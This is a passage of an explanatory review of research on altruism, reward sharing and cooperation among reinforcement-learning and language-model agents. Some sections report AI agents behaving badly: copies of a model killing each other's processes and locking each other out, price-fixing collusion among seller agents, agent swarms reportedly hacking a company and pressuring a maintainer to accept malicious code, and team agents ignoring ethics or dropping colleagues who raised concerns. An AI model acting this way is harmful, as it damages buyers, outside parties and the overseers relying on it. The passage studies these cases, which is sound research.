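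Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, proposed a remedy now known as the *difference reward*. Each agent receives

the group's score − the group's score with that agent's part struck out.

They called it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. In the apple example, an agent gets a reward of 1 if it picks and 0 if it doesn't, whatever the others do. An agent also gets credit for work that benefits only others.

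The part after the minus sign doesn't depend on what the agent does, so any change in the agent's behaviour that raises its difference reward raises the group's score by the same amount. The agent has the same goal as a full altruist but receives a clearer signal. Because the goal is the same, every equilibrium among full altruists remains an equilibrium under difference rewards, including the drivers' detours.

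A clearer reward signal doesn't guarantee good learning either. Psarou and colleagues' driverless cars received something close to a difference reward for the delay they caused, but did worse when that reward had a high weight.

### A common goal and too little information

Agents with a common goal can also get in each other's way because each has too little information about what the others are doing. Wolpert and Tumer describe two routers (devices that forward data), each with one packet to send. A shared link has a total cost equal to the cube of the number of packets on it, and each router also has its own link, which costs 2. The lowest total cost is 3, when one router uses the shared link and the other uses its own. If each router chooses as though the shared link were empty, both use it and the total is 8. Wolpert and Tumer present this as a problem for routers that minimise their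 own costs, but routers minimising the total would make the same choice, because a packet on an empty shared link adds only 1 to the total, compared with 2 on the router's own link.

A router can also pursue the common goal but account only for present costs. In another of their examples, a router sends one packet at a time over link A or link B. A packet's cost on A is the square of A's share of recent packets, and its cost on B is B's share. A router that always picks the cheaper link for the next packet ends up sending about 62% of packets over A, at an average cost of about 0.382. Sending 55% over A would lower the average to about 0.369, but the router misses this improvement because it doesn't account for how each packet raises the cost of later ones.

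Wolpert and Tumer's main simulations concern Braess's paradox. In one small network, an added link raised the average cost per packet from 8.07 to 10.40 when routers used the lowest-cost path for their own packets. When routers learned from difference rewards, the cost fell to 7.88.

The routers that did badly in these simulations were selfish, so the results are not evidence against prosocial agents. The simulations also don't compare difference rewards with a shared reward. A procedure with full knowledge of the traffic made about half of the learning routers' decisions. Without it, they did about as well as the selfish routers on one network and worse on another.

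### Partly selfish agents in Cleanup

Researchers often test reward sharing in *Cleanup*, a simulated public goods problem. Agents move around a map with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. They earn a reward of 1 for each apple they eat and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples stop growing if too much waste builds up in the water.

In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in three teams of two. An agent's *credo* is a set of three weights, adding up to 1, on its own reward, its team's average reward and the whole group's average reward. The table converts some of the paper's 21 credos into altruism weights.

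| Weight on self, team, group | α towards teammate | α towards the rest | Average reward per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | lowest of all 21 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 305.5 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 230.3 |

Agents with α = 0.4 towards everyone earned a third more than full altruists. In typical runs, four of the six full altruists cleaned the river while the other two picked over 700 apples each. At α = 0.4, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 each. (That would make an average of 400 per agent, so the reported 305.5 presumably includes runs that went less well.)

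Full altruists still did better than selfish agents, so this is not altruistic perversity. Increasing altruism helped a great deal up to some point, and increasing it further lost part of the gain. The researchers tried no weight towards the whole group between 0.4 and 1, so we don't know where that point is.

Radke and colleagues suggest credit assignment as the cause, though they didn't test this. A full altruist that picks an apple gets only a sixth of it as reward, the same as when someone else picks one. A small weight on its own reward gives it a more direct signal that picking apples leads to reward.

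The same researchers had 25 agents, split into five teams, play the prisoner's dilemma with randomly chosen partners. Full altruists learned to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible result, while selfish agents quickly learned to defect. Everyone can do well in that game by acting alike, but in Cleanup the agents must also work out who does which job.

### Turning altruism up and down

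*Harvest* is a simulated commons in which apples grow back only if other apples remain nearby, so agents that strip a patch lose it for good. In many versions, an agent can also fire a beam that lowers its own reward by 1 and the reward of any agent it hits by 50.

In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in both games. The agents they favored weighted the other's reward at 0.7 and their own at 0.3, which corresponds to an α of about 2.3 when both earn the same. These agents also preferred equal rewards. The table shows what each pair earned per time step.

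| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| Averse to inequality | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Equal sharing (α = 1) | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| α of about 2.3, with a preference for equality | 0.31 | 0.72 |

Equal sharing did better than selfishness in both games but much worse than the combination. In Cleanup, one equal sharer always did the cleaning while the other ate, but with the combination both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. The combination differed from equal sharing in both altruism and fairness, so we can't tell from the table which mattered more. The Harvest figures also come from a single random seed.

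Wei and colleagues then varied the altruism weight alone. In Harvest, pairs with weak altruism improved early in training and then got worse as they learned to pick apples faster than the apples grew back. The decline shrank as altruism rose, and disappeared when altruism was strong enough. In Cleanup, more altruism led to more cleaning and a more even division of it, until the agents' own rewards hardly counted. At that point, both work and rewards became much less equal.

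With more agents, the group's total reward can rise while one agent is left with nothing. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained five agents in Cleanup and seven in Harvest. Each "benevolent" agent's reward was its own plus a weighted running total of what the others had recently earned. The researchers chose the weights for each type of agent in preliminary runs, then trained each type eight more times.

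| | Cleanup, total | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, total | Harvest, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Benevolent | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Averse to inequality | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Control that ignores others | – | – | 302 | 31 |

In both games, groups of benevolent agents earned much more in total than groups of selfish agents, but their worst-off member earned less than the worst-off selfish agent. In Cleanup, the two poorest benevolent agents did 96% of the cleaning, and in Harvest, a single agent got about 560 of the 657 apples.

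The control agents in the last row also had an extra term in their reward, a running total of their own earnings. They had no information about how the others were doing, yet they earned 43% more than plain selfish agents, which is about a fifth of the gain from benevolence. Some of the gain from benevolence may therefore come from changing the size and timing of the reward signal rather than from concern for others. The control agents also scored highest on a measure that combines output with equality, roughly the geometric mean of the agents' earnings. They scored 42, compared with 30 for selfish agents and 6 for benevolent ones, so a good score on that measure in Harvest doesn't prove that agents have a social preference.

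More altruism sometimes lowered the total. Mohamed and colleagues also trained agents that gave weight to what the others could expect to earn in future, and in Harvest, larger weights made these agents stop harvesting. Among these results, the clearest case of prosocial agents doing worse than selfish ones came when the researchers raised the number of agents in Harvest to nine. Benevolent groups ended with an average total of −2,268, and groups of nearly every other type with a social preference also collapsed, but selfish groups did not.

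### Bad learning or a bad goal?

The collapse with nine agents looks like a failure of learning. Only the beam can push total reward that far below zero, and an agent that values others' rewards has little reason to lose 1 point of reward to make another agent lose 50. A few disastrous runs may also account for much of the average. With seven agents, one type averaged −1,604 with a margin of error of 4,721.

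Agents may instead stop harvesting because they have learned their objective well. A running total of others' apples counts each apple again at many later steps, so even a small weight on it can make an agent value others' apples above its own. If every agent prefers to leave apples for others, no agent harvests any. Reducing the weight would solve this, but better training wouldn't.

Better training wouldn't get more apples to the cleaners either, because an agent trained to maximise the total is rewarded equally whoever eats them. A group can therefore reach its highest total with some members getting nothing. Changing the agents' goal can help. Some of Mohamed and colleagues' inequality-averse agents estimated the others' rewards, including future ones, instead of observing them. In Cleanup, these agents earned a total of 1,353, about 12% less than the benevolent group, and the poorest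 agent got 252.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, propose a goal in which each agent adds up the logarithms of payoffs, so that a loss counts for more if it falls on someone who has little. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium when α is at least

(log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

With payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 1, this threshold is about 0.16, whereas an agent that adds up the payoffs themselves, rather than their logarithms, needs an α of 1/3. The threshold is lower with logarithms because exploiting a cooperator cuts the victim's payoff from 4 to 1, and taking logarithms makes that loss larger relative to the exploiter's gain.

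Radke and colleagues' surplus cleaners are harder to classify. Four full altruists cleaned the river when two would have been enough, but it isn't clear whether the total reward would have risen if only one of them had switched to picking apples. If it would have, the agents missed an improvement that they could have learned from their shared reward. If it wouldn't have, they were in the same position as Whiff and Poof, and even perfect learners could have stayed there. Researchers could find out by programming one of the cleaners to pick apples while freezing the policies of the other five agents.

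Imperfect learning can also help a group. In the prisoner's dilemma experiment, agents that shared rewards only with their teammates mostly learned to cooperate with outsiders too, even though doing so reduced their own team's reward in any single encounter. Better learners might well have defected, leaving the whole population worse off.

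## Experiments and trials with language-model agents

A language model's cooperativeness depends on its training, much of which aims to make it helpful, and on its instructions, rather than on an altruism weight that someone sets. Researchers study the effects of cooperativeness by comparing models or by giving one model different instructions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has also let a helpful model run a real shop.

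### Groups of more cooperative models often earn more

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, which answers straight away, with o1, a *reasoning model* that works through a problem at length before answering. In a four-player public goods game where the pot doubles, GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 one-round trials and o1 in 20.

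Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. (These totals appear to count only what the contributions added, because full contribution in this game can at most double what a group would otherwise have.) In groups with two players of each kind, the contribution rate fell from about 58% to below 50%, because GPT-4o cut its contributions by more than o1 raised its own. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, but a group earned less the more o1 players it had.

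In a game where a player can pay to punish someone for mistreating a third person, GPT-4o, the more cooperative model, punished in 98 of 100 trials, while the reasoning model o1 punished in 59. This pair of models does not fit Hwang and Bowles's theory that kindness makes people slower to punish. In the Claude and DeepSeek families, however, reasoning reduced some kinds of punishment and increased others.

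Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues got a similar result in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason explicitly, contributed about 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, and the reasoning model o1-mini about 5.4. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, cites both studies as signs that training models to reason makes them less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, as in Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment with people, players chose before each round between a community with punishments and rewards and one without. Llama chose the community with sanctions up to 99% of the time and o1-mini 28% of the time. If cooperativeness reduced support for sanctions among these models, Llama should have chosen that community less often than o1-mini. But the models differ in many other ways, so their choices don't show that cooperativeness increased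 support for sanctions.

It is also doubtful that reasoning itself makes models selfish. The best evidence that it does is an experiment in which Li and Shirado made GPT-4o work through a series of steps before choosing. With five or six steps, its contribution rate fell by about 60%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have changed the model's goal as well as how much it reasoned. Turning on extended thinking in Claude 3.7 Sonnet lowered its contributions only from 99 trials in 100 to 93. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, contributed in just 23 trials in 100.

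All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and later ones don't follow a simple trend. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It fell from 50% to 1.5% over several generations of OpenAI's smaller models, but rose from 8% to 57% among Google's Flash models. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated about as often with thinking (26.5%) as without it (28.5%).

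Some of the newer models cooperate only while it benefits them. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round and never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, on a prisoner's dilemma played once. All except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of them switched to full cooperation when the researchers described the partner as similar enough to them. The threshold was a similarity score between 60% and 80%. An agent that expects its partner to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate, much as *Homo moralis* does.

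Outside of games, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* reports a link between how cooperative models are and how well teams of them do scientific work. The link could also arise because better-trained models are better at both.

A willingness to make peace can matter in software work too. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of a model each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed, and they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to shut down each other's processes and lock each other out. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had won by force and then undone its actions. With two older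 models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled. The fighting came from a narrow kind of helpfulness, since each agent was being loyal to its own user.

### Groups that contribute too much

Some tasks need only part of the group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied a collective-risk game in which each player can give up one point per round. If at least half of the players do so, everyone receives two points. In a large group, the average payoff depends on the number of contributors as follows:

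| Share of the group that contributes | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 |
| Just under half | about 0.5 |
| Exactly half | 2.5 |
| Everyone | 2 |

The researchers asked three models to write strategies for 20 rounds and turn them into computer code. Half the prompts asked for a "collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and half asked for a selfish one. They then ran the code in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, with every mixture of the two kinds of strategy.

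Groups did best when about half of their strategies came from collective prompts, because the researchers had set the contribution threshold at half. With larger shares, more players contributed than the group needed. Claude Haiku 4.5 groups needed only about 40% to do well, GPT-5.4 Mini groups about 45% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite groups about 50%. In the researchers' ordinary public goods game, where every contribution helps, groups with many collective prompts did well, and the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when the share fell to around 40%.

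The table shows that too much cooperation reduces a group's payoff by at most a fifth from its best possible level. Everyone still gets twice as much as in a group where nobody contributes, so over-cooperation in this game is wasteful but not altruistic perversity. The worst outcome is when a group has almost enough contributors, because those who contribute get nothing for it.

Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who copied the models and prompts of higher-earning users. In groups of 64, only 9% of users ended up with collective prompts. These groups scored 23% on a scale from the worst possible total to the best, slightly below the roughly 24% they would have scored if nobody had contributed. Groups of four scored 57%. The researchers suggest that over-cooperation may help selfish strategies spread, because when a group has more contributors than it needs, a player who stops contributing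 earns more and harms nobody. As more players do this, the group runs out of spare contributors.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* found more extreme waste. In its game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute up to four per round for ten rounds. If the total falls short of 120, a disaster may destroy everything they have kept. Contributions are never paid back, so they are wasted when the risk of disaster is zero, but four of the five models contributed even then. The researchers also tested adding an instruction that only the player's own final payoff mattered. The table gives average contributions per player. The group needs an average of 20 to reach the target.

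| | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, told to care only about own payoff | 90% risk, told to care only about own payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the selfish instruction, Claude and Gemini players kept nearly twice as much when there was no risk and still contributed their share when the risk was high. But at a risk of 10%, both models still contributed too much, about 20 units, although a group that contributed nothing would have kept 36 per player on average.

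Grok's generosity left its groups worse off than selfish groups at most levels of risk. Under the ordinary prompt, its players kept an average of 5 units each across all levels of risk, when the best possible average was 25.5. Even at a risk of 70%, players who contribute nothing keep 12 on average. Other models gave less when they played alongside Grok. GPT-5.6 Luna normally contributed about 20 at any positive risk, but only 10.5 when all five of its partners were Grok. This free riding did not harm the group, because Grok already contributed more than enough.

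Surplus contributions can also protect a group when one player gives too little. Qwen often stopped contributing in the last round. When one Qwen player joined five Gemini players, who almost always gave exactly their share, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Groups of Claude or Grok players, who gave more than their share, could make up the shortfall.

Both experiments kept the models fixed and changed what the prompts asked for, so the prompts caused the differences. But a prompt is not the same as a lasting disposition. A model may treat "altruistic" as an instruction to contribute, whereas an agent that cared about the group would stop contributing once the group had enough. The over-cooperation may come from this crude reading of the instructions, or from the difficulty of guessing how many others will contribute, rather than from too much concern for the group.

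In comparisons between models, such as GPT-4o and o1, each model's tendency to cooperate comes from its training. But the models also differ in skill, age and much else, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of cooperativeness. Researchers have trained reinforcement-learning agents in Cleanup and Harvest to differ only in how much they value others' payoffs, but none of these language-model experiments did the same with copies of a single model.

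### Trust and compromise in teams

An agent that works with others has to decide how far to believe them. In one of Anthropic's two tests of this, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and the agent could detect this only by noticing that that scout's reports contradicted the others'. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

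In the other experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew something the others did not, and together these private facts pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than chance, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Either agents did not argue hard enough for what they knew, or the others stuck with the apparent consensus.

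Anthropic argues that making agents more trusting would make them more likely to listen to a lone dissenter but also easier for a liar to mislead, and that making them more suspicious would do the reverse. This is plausible for an agent that trusts everyone equally. But the researchers did not vary how trusting any model was, and Mythos 5 did best on both tests. A model that is good at judging whom to believe can apparently resist a liar and still listen to a lone dissenter.

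In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) studied how teams of agents use an expert member. In one task, four agents imagined that they were adrift after a yacht fire and ranked 15 items by usefulness. One agent had the information behind the correct ranking. After four rounds of discussion, the team's answer had 56% more error than the expert's own. Telling the team who the expert was didn't help, and its answer then had 59% more error. Teams also did much worse than the expert in similar exercises about a crash on the Moon and a student election. These experiments used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both small models from 2024.

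The transcripts suggest why, since teams in the Moon and election tasks did worse when non-experts proposed a middle position or the expert gave way, and better when non-experts adopted the expert's view. Making every agent less agreeable would therefore be a poor remedy, because the non-experts needed to defer more and the expert less. These findings are only correlations from about 30 conversations per task. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable causes the compromising, but they did not compare the models with versions without this training.

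They also tested newer models on standard question sets, where different models were best at different questions. Their headline figure, a loss of up to 41%, compares the team with an ideal that always picks a model with the right answer if there is one. Against the best single model, the teams' results look much less bad:

| Percentage correct | Team | Team told who was best on each question | Best single model | Ideal pick for each question |
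|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

Without help, teams roughly matched their best member on four of the five sets and fell well short on MATH-500. When told which member was best on each question, they beat the best single model on four sets. The researchers used the correct answers to identify that member, so a real team would seldom have this information.

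Compromise has an advantage when a member means harm. Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team. The team's results barely suffered, perhaps because the other agents diluted the saboteur's opinion just as they did the expert's.

### Collusion

Agents that work well together may do so at other people's expense. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market where each could buy the same product at a wholesale price of 10 and resell it. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. If buyers choose the cheapest seller, textbook theory predicts that competition in a single round will push the price down to about 10.

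When the agents could message each other privately, they began colluding almost at once. One pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without private messages, they still colluded by matching each other's public prices to the penny.

If the price rises from 10 to 14, a buyer who would have paid up to 15 still buys, and the seller gains the 4 that the buyer loses, so their combined gain is unchanged. A buyer who would have paid at most 12 does not buy, and the gain of 2 from that sale is lost. Anthropic did not measure the buyers' losses. The experiment also does not show that cooperative dispositions cause collusion, since these sellers had selfish goals. In a repeated market, keeping prices high can serve each seller's own interest, for the same reason that grim trigger can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's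 dilemma. Sellers who cared about each other would have even less reason to undercut, but they might keep prices low if they also cared about buyers.

Collusion can also happen inside a team. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting coalitions of agents that pursue a side goal and damage the team's shared task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes cases outside the laboratory in which agents cooperated effectively with each other and harmed people outside the group. In one, a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. In another, Anthropic agents coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The foundation expects it to be hard to get agents to cooperate without also colluding.

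### An obliging shopkeeper

In 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a Claude model, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It could search the web for suppliers, set prices and chat with customers, most of them Anthropic employees. Willison, in *Project Vend*, identifies the model as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and quotes its instruction to generate profits and a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also cooperated in all 100 of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma trials.

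Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods, but Anthropic's *Project Vend* concluded that it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully. The shop lost money over time. According to Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), employees amused themselves by talking Claudius into selling things, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. Claudius had been instructed to make a profit, but it still habitually gave customers what they asked for.

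The shop's losses overstate the harm to social welfare, because a customer who pays less than a product is worth to them gains part of what the shop loses. Suppose a cube costs the shop $80 and Claudius sells it for $50 to someone who thinks it is worth $60. The shop loses $30 and the buyer gains $10, so the two together lose $20. If the buyer had valued the cube at more than $80, the two together would have gained. The larger danger is that a business that keeps losing money will close, and its customers will no longer be able to use it.

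For the second phase, Anthropic added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, to manage Claudius by setting business goals and approving plans. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts then fell by about 80%, giveaways halved and the shop became profitable. But Anthropic didn't run a shop without a manager for comparison, and models were improving quickly, so it isn't clear how much the manager contributed. Claudius also remained easy to manipulate. During a vote on what to call the new chief executive, it accepted that an employee had been elected to the post, and the people supervising the project had to take back control.

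Project Vend shows how people can exploit a helpful agent, but it doesn't isolate helpfulness as the cause, because the model was also inexperienced at business. *Agents of Chaos* suggests more generally that even a model that is strong at isolated tasks can fail in new ways once it has tools, a memory and delegated authority.

### Good agents, poor groups

Groups of capable or well-behaved agents can also do badly for reasons largely unrelated to how cooperative they are. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents running on very small, old language models, such as GPT-2, repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only some of them. When the resource could serve fewer than about half of them, agents that in effect tossed suitably weighted coins overloaded it least. When it could serve more, a mixture of different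 models that also learned from experience did better. Mori and Johnson (2026) found in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* that larger commercial models often did worse than coin tosses too, and that the more capable ones caused more failures.

Johnson's agents differed in what he calls disposition, meaning their tendency to follow or oppose a model's forecast of demand. Disposition in this sense did not involve concern for others, so his results don't show whether kinder agents would have shared the resource better or worse.

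Sometimes even a selfish agent would do better to act differently from the rest. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each agent its own job to run on one of two servers. In one test, nine agents had a last chance to finish their jobs. Server A could take six jobs and server B two. An official report still listed A as broken, but the agents also saw a record of a job that had just succeeded there. All nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose A, so six jobs finished and B went unused. Eight jobs could have finished if two agents had chosen B.

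An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have had a two-in-three chance of success at A and certain success at B. The group lacked a way for identical agents with identical information to make different choices, as in Regan's example, where the best result requires exactly one of two people to push a button. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) describe another effect of interaction in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. When pairs of agents earned points for choosing the same word, populations of individually neutral models could still come to favour one word, more predictably as the population grew.

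The experiments in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) come closest to ordinary office work. Claude Opus 4.1 did the same tasks both as a single agent and as a team of agents with different roles. Ten were consultancy tasks, which involved writing business proposals based on real cases in which American regulators had accused companies of breaking the law. The other two were software tasks, which involved building a news recommender and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

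On a scale from 0 to 1, the consultancy teams scored 0.55 higher than single agents on business value and 0.48 lower on ethics. Human raters also judged the teams' proposals less ethical. Agents with narrow tasks, such as making financial projections, tended to ignore the wider consequences, and some stopped emailing colleagues who raised concerns. In the software team, one agent proposed evaluating the recommender in a way that favoured misinformation. The colleague who reviewed the proposal had built a more balanced system, but approved it without objecting.

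That reviewer may have been too accommodating, but Shen and colleagues did not vary how accommodating the agents were. In one test they varied the share of agents with benign prompts and the share told to ignore ethics. Groups with a larger share of benign agents scored higher on ethics and lower on business. But the prompts concerned how agents should treat outsiders, not how willingly they should work with each other.

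Replacing Opus 4.1 with the newer Opus 4.5 shrank the ethics gap in the consultancy task from 0.48 to about 0.05, and the gap in the sepsis task from 0.15 to about 0.01. In the news task, single agents and teams became more careful by the same amount with the newer model, so the gap between them did not change.

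## Designing better agents or better mechanisms

Shen and colleagues made their teams more ethical by switching to a newer model, but they could instead have kept the old model and reorganised the teams. Anyone who wants a group to do better can similarly change the agents or the mechanism they interact under.

### The case for mechanisms

In the 1740s the philosopher David Hume advised people designing a constitution to assume that every man is a knave. He thought this maxim was "true in politics" but "false in fact", which he found strange. He explained this by saying that people who would be ashamed to cheat for themselves will do it for their party, whose members applaud them. An AI agent that books or bargains for a user is in a somewhat similar position, because it acts for someone who may be pleased with the result.

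A mechanism that works among selfish agents also works among agents of unknown origin, which is useful because a company can shape its own agents but not the ones they will meet. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) points out that engineers can program what a self-driving car values but not what its passengers value. A passenger who finds the car too considerate of other traffic can buy a different one.

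Competition between developers makes this worse. Suppose two people each buy an AI agent to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, with payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0. Each can choose an agent that always cooperates or one that always defects. The defecting agent earns its owner more whichever one the other person buys, so the choice of agent is itself a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that sells only the cooperative agent will therefore lose customers.

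*CoopEval* tested this pressure on six language models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. Each model was told to maximise its own points. The average payoff was 0.07, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. GPT-4o, the only model that cooperated much, earned the least. When the researchers simulated users moving to models that earned more, GPT-4o disappeared and the average payoff fell to 0.02.

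The pressure would ease if buyers could check each other's agents. An agent that cooperates only with agents that would cooperate with it gets 3 when it meets another agent like it and 2 when it meets a defector, so nobody loses by buying one. But a buyer could show one program and run another, so buyers would still need a mechanism to make the check reliable.

### The case for agents

No rule covers every harmful act. If the law on the ten factories limits only how many tonnes of waste each may release, a selfish owner can stay within the limit by switching to a cheaper chemical that is twice as poisonous. An owner who cares about the town downstream won't make the switch, even though the law allows it.

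Enforcement is also expensive. If concern for the town had led the factory owners to make the cuts the law required, the total cost would have been £160,000 a year instead of £180,000.

Someone also has to be willing to set up the rules. A court benefits everyone in a town, including people who didn't help pay for it, so knaves will leave the work to others, just as some contributors in the evolutionary models left the punishing to others. If the judge is a knave too, someone else has to supervise them.

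Even a mechanism that works as intended may leave a bad equilibrium in place. *CoopEval* proves that contracts, mediators and sufficiently long repetition all let selfish agents sustain full cooperation. But if each agent expects the others to defect and reject every contract, no agent gains by behaving differently.

### Fines that weaken a motive

Rules can also damage the goodwill that would otherwise have helped them work. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Over the following weeks, lateness roughly doubled at those centres, while it barely changed at the four without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness stayed high.

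This is the *crowding out of motives*, the reverse of the crowding out of institutions. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. If guilt had deterred a parent as much as a charge of 15 shekels would have, replacing it with a fine of 10 weakened the deterrent by the equivalent of 5 shekels. But on this account, lateness should have risen again when the fine ended, unless some of the guilt came back, and lateness did not rise. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that parents hadn't known what the centre might do to someone who was often late. They learned from the fine that it would do nothing very terrible, and they still knew this after the fine ended.

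Samuel Bowles argues in *The Moral Economy* (2016) that an incentive can change people's motives, for instance by suggesting that the authority distrusts them or that self-interest is appropriate in the situation. Economists often assume instead that incentives add to whatever good motives people already have and leave those motives unchanged. If Bowles is right, rules designed for selfish people might make more people selfish.

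Bowles accepts that the argument has limits. Crowding out usually makes an incentive less effective without reversing its effect, and a large enough fine would presumably have brought the parents in on time. Incentives can also strengthen good motives. In 2002, after a publicity campaign, Ireland introduced a tax of 15 cents on plastic shopping bags, and bag use soon fell by more than 90%. The tax was small, but people seem to have taken it as a sign that using the bags was wrong. People who cooperate only if others do may also contribute more willingly when they know that free riders will be penalized.

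### Tolls can backfire as altruism does

A *marginal-cost toll* charges drivers for the delay they cause others, so selfish drivers choose the routes that altruistic drivers would. It can therefore do the same harm as altruism when only some drivers respond to it.

*Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?* (Brown and Marden, 2019) shows that tolls can lengthen the average trip even when nobody is altruistic. Its network differs only in scale from the Braess network with a 60-minute bypass in the section on congestion, where altruists took the bypass and raised the average trip from 40 minutes to 50. Tolls can have the same effect if half the drivers ignore them, perhaps because their employers pay. The drivers who mind paying take the bypass, and the others fill both congestible roads.

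Brown and Marden prove that if each road's toll depends only on that road's own delay and traffic, any toll formula that lowers the price of anarchy over all networks makes some network slower than it would be without tolls. The proof assumes that networks can take any form and that some drivers may be almost indifferent to money. A planner who knows the whole network, the amount of traffic and how much each driver minds paying can set fixed tolls that produce the best possible traffic pattern. On parallel roads, even a planner without that knowledge can set tolls that never make traffic slower than it would be without them. Brown notes that his results on partly altruistic traffic also apply to tolls that some drivers ignore.

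Tolls do have the advantage that they can apply to everyone. On Brown's three roads, altruists did harm because ordinary drivers took the space the altruists left on the narrow road. If ordinary drivers must also pay a toll equivalent to 20 minutes to use that road, they stay on the free motorway, and the average travel time remains 20 minutes.

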